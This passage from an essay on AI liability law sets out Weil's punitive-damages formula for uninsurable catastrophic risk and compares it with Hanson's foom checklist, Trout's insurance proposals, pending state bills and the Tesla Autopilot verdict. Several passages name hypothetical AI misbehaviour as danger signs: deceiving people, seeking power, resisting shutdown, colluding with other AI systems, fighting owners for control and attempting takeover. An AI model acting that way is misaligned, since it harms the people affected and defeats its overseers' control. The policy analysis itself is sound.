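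This is a good objection to strict liability with compensatory damages alone, but Weil's punitive damages partly answer it. The expected uninsurable harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. A near miss would therefore cost the developer $40 billion more if it had chosen the riskier release, and the developer might have the money to pay.

Strict liability alone doesn't make punitive damages available, because American courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement, as Calandrillo had already urged for injurers in general. Weil considers this a much bigger request than strict liability and thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to grant it. Other scholars want to limit or bar punitive damages in AI cases, a position that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, contrasts with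 Weil's.

### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gave this formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *S* is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- *N* is the total expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct.
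- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- *EA* is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

Elasticity here measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2, because 10% is a fifth of 50%. A general fix for deception in the clinical-trial system might have a high elasticity. A filter that blocks false statements in recruitment letters would protect patients but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

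Using Weil's odds from the interview, suppose a system carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths and a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, which means 8 billion deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, so *N* is $81 billion. Suppose also that *CT* is $200 million and one injured patient lost $2 million, or 1% of *CT*. If the patient's injury has average elasticity, *S* is 1% of $81 billion, or $810 million. Adding the $2 million in compensation gives total damages of $812 million, which is 406 times the patient's harm.

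The elasticity ratio can change this figure a good deal. If the average elasticity is 0.5, a patient whose injury has an elasticity of 1 receives twice as much in punitive damages, or $1.62 billion, while one whose injury has an elasticity of 0.2 receives $324 million.

But only the ratio of the elasticities matters, not their size. If every harm that reached court had an elasticity of 0.01, *EP/EA* would still average one and the developer would still owe all of *N*, although preventing those harms would barely reduce the risk of catastrophe. If juries could measure *N* exactly for each developer, how they divided it among plaintiffs wouldn't affect deterrence. The weights are useful because juries can only estimate *N* roughly. A developer will therefore try to avoid the lawsuits themselves, and the weights give it the most reason to avoid the ones linked to catastrophe.

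Extinction accounts for almost 99% of *N* in this example, so the award depends heavily on the very small probability assigned to it. If the chance of extinction is one in 10 million instead of one in a million, *N* falls to $9 billion and the multiplier to 46. If it is one in 100,000, *N* rises to $801 billion and the multiplier to 4,006. Weil accepts that the punitive award itself becomes too large to collect at some level of risk.

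Weil's proposal also faces a legal problem, because in almost every US state a lawsuit over a death covers the losses of relatives and the victim's losses before dying, but not the value of the victim's life to the victim. Under a literal reading of these rules, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, since there would be no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would award nothing, but he would still change the statutes to remove the problem.

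Weil also suggests sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, since the damages can deter the developer even if the plaintiff doesn't receive the whole sum.

### The link to Polinsky and Shavell

At average elasticity, the plaintiff's total damages are *CP + N × CP/CT*, which is the same as

*CP × (CT + N)/CT*

The multiplier is therefore *(CT + N)/CT*. Its reciprocal, *CT/(CT + N)*, is the share of the system's expected harm for which courts could make the injurer pay. In the worked case that share is $200 million out of $81.2 billion, or about 0.25%, so the multiplier is 406. Weil in effect divides the harm by this share, whereas Polinsky and Shavell divide it by the chance that the injurer pays.

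A polluter who pays for one leak in twenty has also hurt people with the other nineteen, but in Weil's scheme the harm that goes unpaid for usually hasn't happened. He acknowledges that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from risks that never came about. The *TXO* decision comes fairly close, because the leading opinion weighed the losses that a scheme to claim oil and gas rights could have caused. But TXO was trying to take those rights, while an AI developer isn't trying to cause a catastrophe.

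Craswell's warning about flat multipliers also applies here. If a court calculated the figure of 406 once and used it for every AI developer, a developer would save $406 for each dollar of small harm it prevented and nothing for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula avoids this only if the court estimates *N* and *CT* separately for each system. A developer that makes catastrophe less likely then pays less, even if small accidents remain as common.

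### Expected harm or harm done

Weil's post is ambiguous about whether *CT* means expected or actual harm, and the choice can change the result tenfold or more. The post defines *CT* as the total *expected* compensable harm. Later it suggests that *CT* should be easy to estimate, because a company would withdraw a system that proved to be misaligned, and the court could then add up the harm the system had done. The two quantities differ unless a near miss was certain to happen.

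Suppose a near miss has a 10% chance of happening and would injure 1,000 patients, who would lose $2 million each. The harm done is then $2 billion and the expected harm is $200 million, as in the worked case. *N* is still $81 billion.

| What the court uses | Punitive damages per patient | Total if the near miss happens | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CT* as expected harm ($200 million) | $810 million | $810 billion | $81 billion |
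| *CT* as harm done ($2 billion) | $81 million | $81 billion | $8.1 billion |
| *CT* as harm done, with *N* divided by 10% | $810 million | $810 billion | $81 billion |

If *CT* is the harm done, the developer pays *N* when a near miss happens and nothing when it doesn't, so its expected payment is a tenth of what it should be. Dividing *N* by the chance of a near miss corrects this. This is the Polinsky–Shavell rule with the near miss in place of the successful lawsuit. The developer would then owe $810 billion after a near miss, far more than insurance would cover.

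The meaning of *CT* also affects what developers do. Weil claims that a developer couldn't reduce its expected punitive damages by preventing only small harms, unless it eliminated them. That is true if *CT* means expected harm, because halving the chance of a near miss doubles the award for each one. If *CT* means harm done, halving the chance of a near miss halves the developer's expected punitive damages, even if the risk of catastrophe is unchanged. The developer would then have a strong reason to suppress the warning signs without reducing the danger.

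Weil seems to have had the smaller bill in mind. In his example, a developer that created a one-in-a-million risk of extinction pays a millionth of the value of extinction, spread across all the related cases. In the interview, he added that the scheme only works if each dangerous system is very likely to cause a near miss before any catastrophe. If that probability is 90%, the expected payment falls short by only 10%. How often near misses will come first is a separate question, which a court must also estimate if it divides by their probability.

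### Estimating *N*

Weil proposes to estimate *N* with model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do. Evaluators would list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable.

Suppose evaluators find a 1-in-1,000 chance that a system could cause human extinction, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would do so if it could. The combined chance is one in a million, so if all human lives are valued at $80 quadrillion, this possibility adds $80 billion to *N*. Weil regards the sum over all the listed possibilities as a lower bound because evaluators will miss some, but this holds only if their estimates for the listed ones aren't too high. He would also have them look for more general signs of danger, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown, colluding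 with other AI systems and pursuing long-term goals.

The court would set *N* at what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system, using the information that the developer had or should have had. The timing matters because a near miss shows that the system was probably misaligned, but also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the developer will now withdraw or retrain it. By the time of the trial, the remaining risk may be close to zero.

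Weil says in his post that evaluators may use the near miss to decide which dangers to investigate, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers were. He was a little less strict in the AXRP interview two months later, where he said a court could learn from how the system failed, because the failure might reveal what the developer should have known.

Rival experts would testify, and the jury would choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached. Weil isn't much troubled by mistakes, as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. His formula has an advantage over *H/p* here. The award rises in direct proportion to *N*, so estimates of *N* that are right on average produce awards that are right on average. Estimates of *CT* that are right on average don't, because *CT* is in the denominator.

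But estimates of very rare events tend to be wrong by factors of ten, and such errors don't cancel out. Suppose the true chance of extinction is one in a million, and juries are equally likely to settle on one in 10 million or one in 100,000. One guess is ten times too low and the other is ten times too high, so their average is about five times too high. Viscusi's mock jurors struggled with a much simpler formula even when he gave them the numbers.

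### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a rule that doesn't require estimating the chance of catastrophe. *Foom Liability* (Hanson 2023) addresses "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson considered himself less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and do little harm if it wasn't. He reasoned that such a specific disaster should have many near misses for every full catastrophe, so making owners pay more the closer the miss would also lead them to work to prevent the worst case. Like Weil, he wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance.

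Hanson's formula for total damages is

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *N* is the number of danger signs that contributed to it, not Weil's expected harm. The eight signs are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, was negligently monitored by its owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole property from others. *M* is a fixed sum above zero, so that even a tiny harm leads to a substantial payment. Each sign multiplies the damages by *F*, a number greater than one. Hanson left lawmakers to set the values of *M* and *F*.

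Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. If a court finds that the clinical-trial system acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks and deceived people, the patient who lost $2 million is owed $3 million doubled three times, or $24 million. If the system had also fought its owners for control, the figure would be $48 million. With all eight signs, it would be $768 million, which is close to the $812 million from Weil's formula only because of the values chosen for *M* and *F*.

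Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries less discretion, but Weil doubts that the list would reduce it much. Many of the signs are matters of degree, so a court would still have to decide, for example, whether a system was self-improving enough to count. He also sees no good reason to give all eight signs equal weight. A developer that made catastrophe much less likely would pay less under Hanson's rule only if the improvement also removed one of the signs.

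Weil sees the appeal of a rule that a jury can apply. If researchers found a formula that roughly matched his own but used quantities that are easier to estimate, he would be willing to have legislatures require juries to follow it. In 2024, he didn't think anyone knew enough yet to write such a formula.

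## Whether the proposal would work, and the alternatives

A developer can pay for a catastrophe in advance only if it has the money when a near miss happens. That limits how large a catastrophe Weil's scheme can cover.

### How large a catastrophe the scheme can cover

Suppose a catastrophe would do harm *L* and has probability *q*. To face the full risk, the developer must expect to pay *qL*. Let *w* be the expected number of near misses for each expected catastrophe, so that *wq* near misses happen on average. If a court can collect at most *K* after each one, the developer expects to pay no more than *wqK*. That is enough only if

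*L ≤ w × K*

The probability of catastrophe cancels out. If *K* is $10 billion, which Weil says is roughly the largest insurance policy, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover $10 trillion, or a million deaths, while ten would cover only $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. Weil's paper sets the limit of insurability at $1 trillion, though he told AXRP that the right figure is an open question.

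Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that the most commercial cover any company holds is $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses, so a single $1 trillion policy would put nearly all of it at risk. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for AI catastrophes, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the coverage limit. He expected the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

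| Most a court can collect after a near miss (*K*) | Near misses needed per catastrophe that kills a million people | Near misses needed per human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (AI catastrophe cover that insurers might sell) | 20,000 | 160 million |
| $10 billion (Weil's figure for large policies) | 1,000 | 8 million |
| $20 billion (Trout's upper limit for one company) | 500 | 4 million |
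| $300 billion (a very large company's own assets) | 33 | 267,000 |
| $1 trillion (the threshold in Weil's paper) | 10 | 80,000 |

These ratios are less hopeless than they look, because *w* is high when the catastrophe is very unlikely. If extinction has a one-in-a-million chance and one near miss is certain to come first, *w* is a million and *K* has to be $80 billion. If the near miss has a 10% chance, *K* has to be $800 billion. But the scheme works worst for the most dangerous systems. If the chance of extinction is one in 1,000, *K* has to be $80 trillion even when the near miss is certain.

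The proposal works better for smaller catastrophes. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives a version of his clinical-trial example with smaller numbers, in which 100 patients are injured and the system has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages, a total that a large company could pay.

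Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Trout thought a $20 billion liability very unlikely to bankrupt any of them. It could plausibly bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic, valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion in the first half of 2025, might have survived by raising more money. OpenAI's sales have grown several times over since then. Trout concluded that the race for market share is a bigger problem for the industry than inability to pay. But he was considering a liability of $20 billion, and Weil's formula can produce one of $81 billion or $810 billion.

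A punitive award larger than *K* has the same weakness as any other judgment that would bankrupt the defendant. If the award after a near miss would bankrupt a developer whether the risk of catastrophe was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, the developer saves nothing by reducing the risk from the first level to the second.

Weil's main answer is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't buy enough coverage or raise the money to self-insure couldn't release the system. This would stop some dangerous releases, but at present it might stop nearly all of them, because insurers offer so little coverage.

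### Suppressing the near misses

The number of near misses also depends on what developers do. Suppose a developer installs a monitor that catches small frauds before anyone gets hurt but wouldn't stop a catastrophe, and the chance of a near miss falls from 10% to 5%. If the court divides the expected uninsurable harm of $81 billion by that chance, the award doubles from $810 billion to $1.62 trillion, which should keep the developer's expected payment at $81 billion. But a developer with $300 billion can't pay more than that in either case, so its expected payment falls from $30 billion to $15 billion, although the risk of catastrophe hasn't changed.

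Weil admits that developers might suppress near misses. In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he replied that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity, the extent to which preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. In his published formula, however, elasticity only determines how plaintiffs share a fixed total, so developers would still gain by suppressing all the near misses at once.

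The comment describes a stricter rule, under which punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also reduce the larger risk. If the monitor is the cheapest way, the patients get almost nothing extra. The developer then has little to gain from suppressing near misses, but it also pays almost nothing for the risk of catastrophe.

Nobody knows how often near misses would come before a catastrophe. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do great harm and get away with it. Weil replied that even such a system might produce a near miss, such as a failed takeover. He added that the scheme could work without any near misses if developers expected them and took care to avoid them. He accepts that other policies are necessary for dangers that give no warning.

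### Taxing the risk directly

If a court can estimate the expected uninsurable harm, a government could charge the same amount as a tax when the developer releases the system. In the example above, the tax would be $81 billion. A developer with $300 billion could pay that, but not the $810 billion that a court would have to award after a near miss with a 10% chance of happening.

Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, thinks a similar tax is a poor fit for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and victims can often trace the harm to one system. A tax on size would therefore make careful and careless developers pay the same amount for systems of the same size. Weil also argues that a jury knows more than a regulator, because it has seen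 how the system failed.

That advantage is smaller than it seems, because the jury would have to estimate the risk as it stood at release. If unbiased errors by juries matter little, as Weil holds, then so do unbiased errors by a tax office. His stronger argument is that a charge has to fall when a developer takes more care. A court would examine in detail one system that had failed, while a tax office would have to examine every system that closely before release.

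Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a tax of this kind in the form of compulsory government insurance. He raised four objections to Weil's plan. First, it has no precedent and might violate the Due Process Clause. Second, harms that correlate with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Third, courts would estimate the correlation erratically and without using all the available information. Fourth, the signal to developers would be so indirect that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers. The last objection is realistic, because in the $81 billion example an expert who persuaded the jury to halve its estimate of the extinction risk would save the developer $40 billion.

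Under Trout's plan, developers above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and regular surveys of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each one is. The surveys would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer, predicts what the others will answer, and earns money if their own answer is more common than people predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest will earn the most by being honest themselves. To stop developers from understating the risk, the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when it set that developer's fee.

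The fees would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors.

The survey can reward honest opinions, but nobody can check them against catastrophes that haven't happened. The fee may also fail to reward developers for being careful. Trout criticised the indemnity fees for American nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output. Yet his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on the answers would be the same for careful and careless developers who used the same amount, so the survey would also have to ask about each developer's precautions.

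### What courts and legislatures are doing

Weil thinks a statute dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern for fair notice, because it would warn companies in advance. But he told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many state legislators fear the technology lobby. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommended wider punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

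Recent bills mostly take other approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would exempt developers who publish safety reports from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposes the bill and supports another that would require safety plans and create an incident-reporting system.

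The Illinois bill would apply the recklessness test even to compensatory damages. Victims of most near misses could still sue, because their losses would fall below the threshold. But a developer could argue that it shouldn't pay in advance for a catastrophe that the law would excuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes of about the same size. It would help the victims of a disaster that killed 200 people, because a large company could pay for their losses. It does not cover punitive damages, near misses or compulsory insurance, so it would do little about disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

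California's 2025 law requires large AI companies to disclose risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explained in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Michigan generally doesn't allow punitive damages but has considered letting minors sue for them over harm from chatbots, according to *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*.

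Two proposals in Congress could make Weil's scheme easier to run. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explained that under the AI LEAD Act, a company that deploys an AI system may be liable in place of an insolvent developer. This would give plaintiffs a second source of money. Another bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for skipping mandatory federal evaluations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Courts could use the evaluation results to estimate risk.

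The best-known punitive award over an automated system is against Tesla. In 2019 a driver in a car equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, bent down to look for his phone and hit two people standing beside a parked car, killing one. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the award was $42.6 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages.

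The total is 5.7 times the compensatory damages, so the multiplier rule would support it if Tesla paid for about one such crash in six. That is plausible, because Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described a strategy of blaming the driver. But the briefs on Tesla's side of the appeal are about blame and ratios. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Weil's patients would receive 200 times their compensatory damages, far above that limit.

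### How much the law needs to change

Some scholars doubt that AI requires new liability rules on this scale. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that courts can handle many AI cases with existing law, because they can judge whether a company behaved reasonably or its product was defective without knowing how the system reached its decision. They would use negligence for some kinds of AI and strict liability for others. A July 2026 study of 559 opinions, described in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, found that federal judges relied mainly on existing doctrines.

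Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability because of its cost. A patient's health insurance may already cover a hospital bill. If the developer must also insure against that bill, customers pay for the same coverage again through higher prices. Strict liability could therefore leave them worse off even if it made products safer. By contrast, Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make AI companies pay for physical injuries regardless of fault, because health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products and users therefore have little financial reason to avoid them.

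Geistfeld's objection is serious for everyday accidents. It has less force against charging for extinction, which no health insurance covers. But customers would also pay for Weil's punitive damages through prices, and most would get no payout.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. It can also make the company safer if the insurer inspects it, sets conditions and charges more for greater risk. Trout reviewed the evidence and found that insurers are best at making companies safer when the losses are rare and very large. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduced catastrophic leaks but did little about routine pollution, or even made it worse. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its prices based on what it finds.

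Trout would therefore require insurance only from the few leading AI developers, only for specified catastrophes, and with limits of at least $2 billion. Developers could not meet the requirement with subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Ideally, they would form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to pool the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

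This plan doesn't need near misses to reach court, and it could restrain developers who underestimate the danger. But the insurer loses no more than its $2 billion policy limit, so it has no direct reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Trout expects precautions against insurable catastrophes to reduce existential risk to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Weil's scheme depends on a similar correlation.

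Insurers may also misprice the risk. Trout found that they handled nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the long Covid lockdowns took them by surprise. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, into a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States. That is encouraging for ordinary AI losses but less so for catastrophes, because Trout notes that most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

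Compulsory insurance isn't a substitute for liability either. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law also makes them liable.

### Tort law or regulation

In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators can take over. According to Weil, they doubted tort law could handle very large harms, worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, and thought courts might move too slowly. They also suggested learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of nuclear plant operators and required them to insure up to the limit.

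Weil answers that regulators can require only known precautions, while developers who expect to pay for the remaining risk have a reason to look for new ones. Regulators also have to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, in order to decide how strict to be. He rejects Price-Anderson as a model because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, prefers the nuclear model, with strict liability for the developer alone, a cap on that liability and compulsory insurance. He doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them scale back their work. But Weil wants some developers to scale back, and would like one that sees a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to wait for better safety tools.

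The dispute is partly about who can find out which precautions work. If regulators know, they can require those precautions without waiting for an accident or worrying about whether the developer can pay. If only the developers can find out, rules will miss much of the risk, and a financial charge is more useful. The two can also be combined, as long as the regulations don't block lawsuits.

Weil concedes that tort law cannot address some dangers. It would do little if governments took over AI development or if foreign courts refused to enforce American judgments. A developer may also be unable to defend itself against hackers working for a foreign state. Tort law also cannot deal with competitive pressure. If Meta released a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous system, no court would hold Meta liable for the damage. Weil therefore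 thinks open-source releases may need direct regulation.
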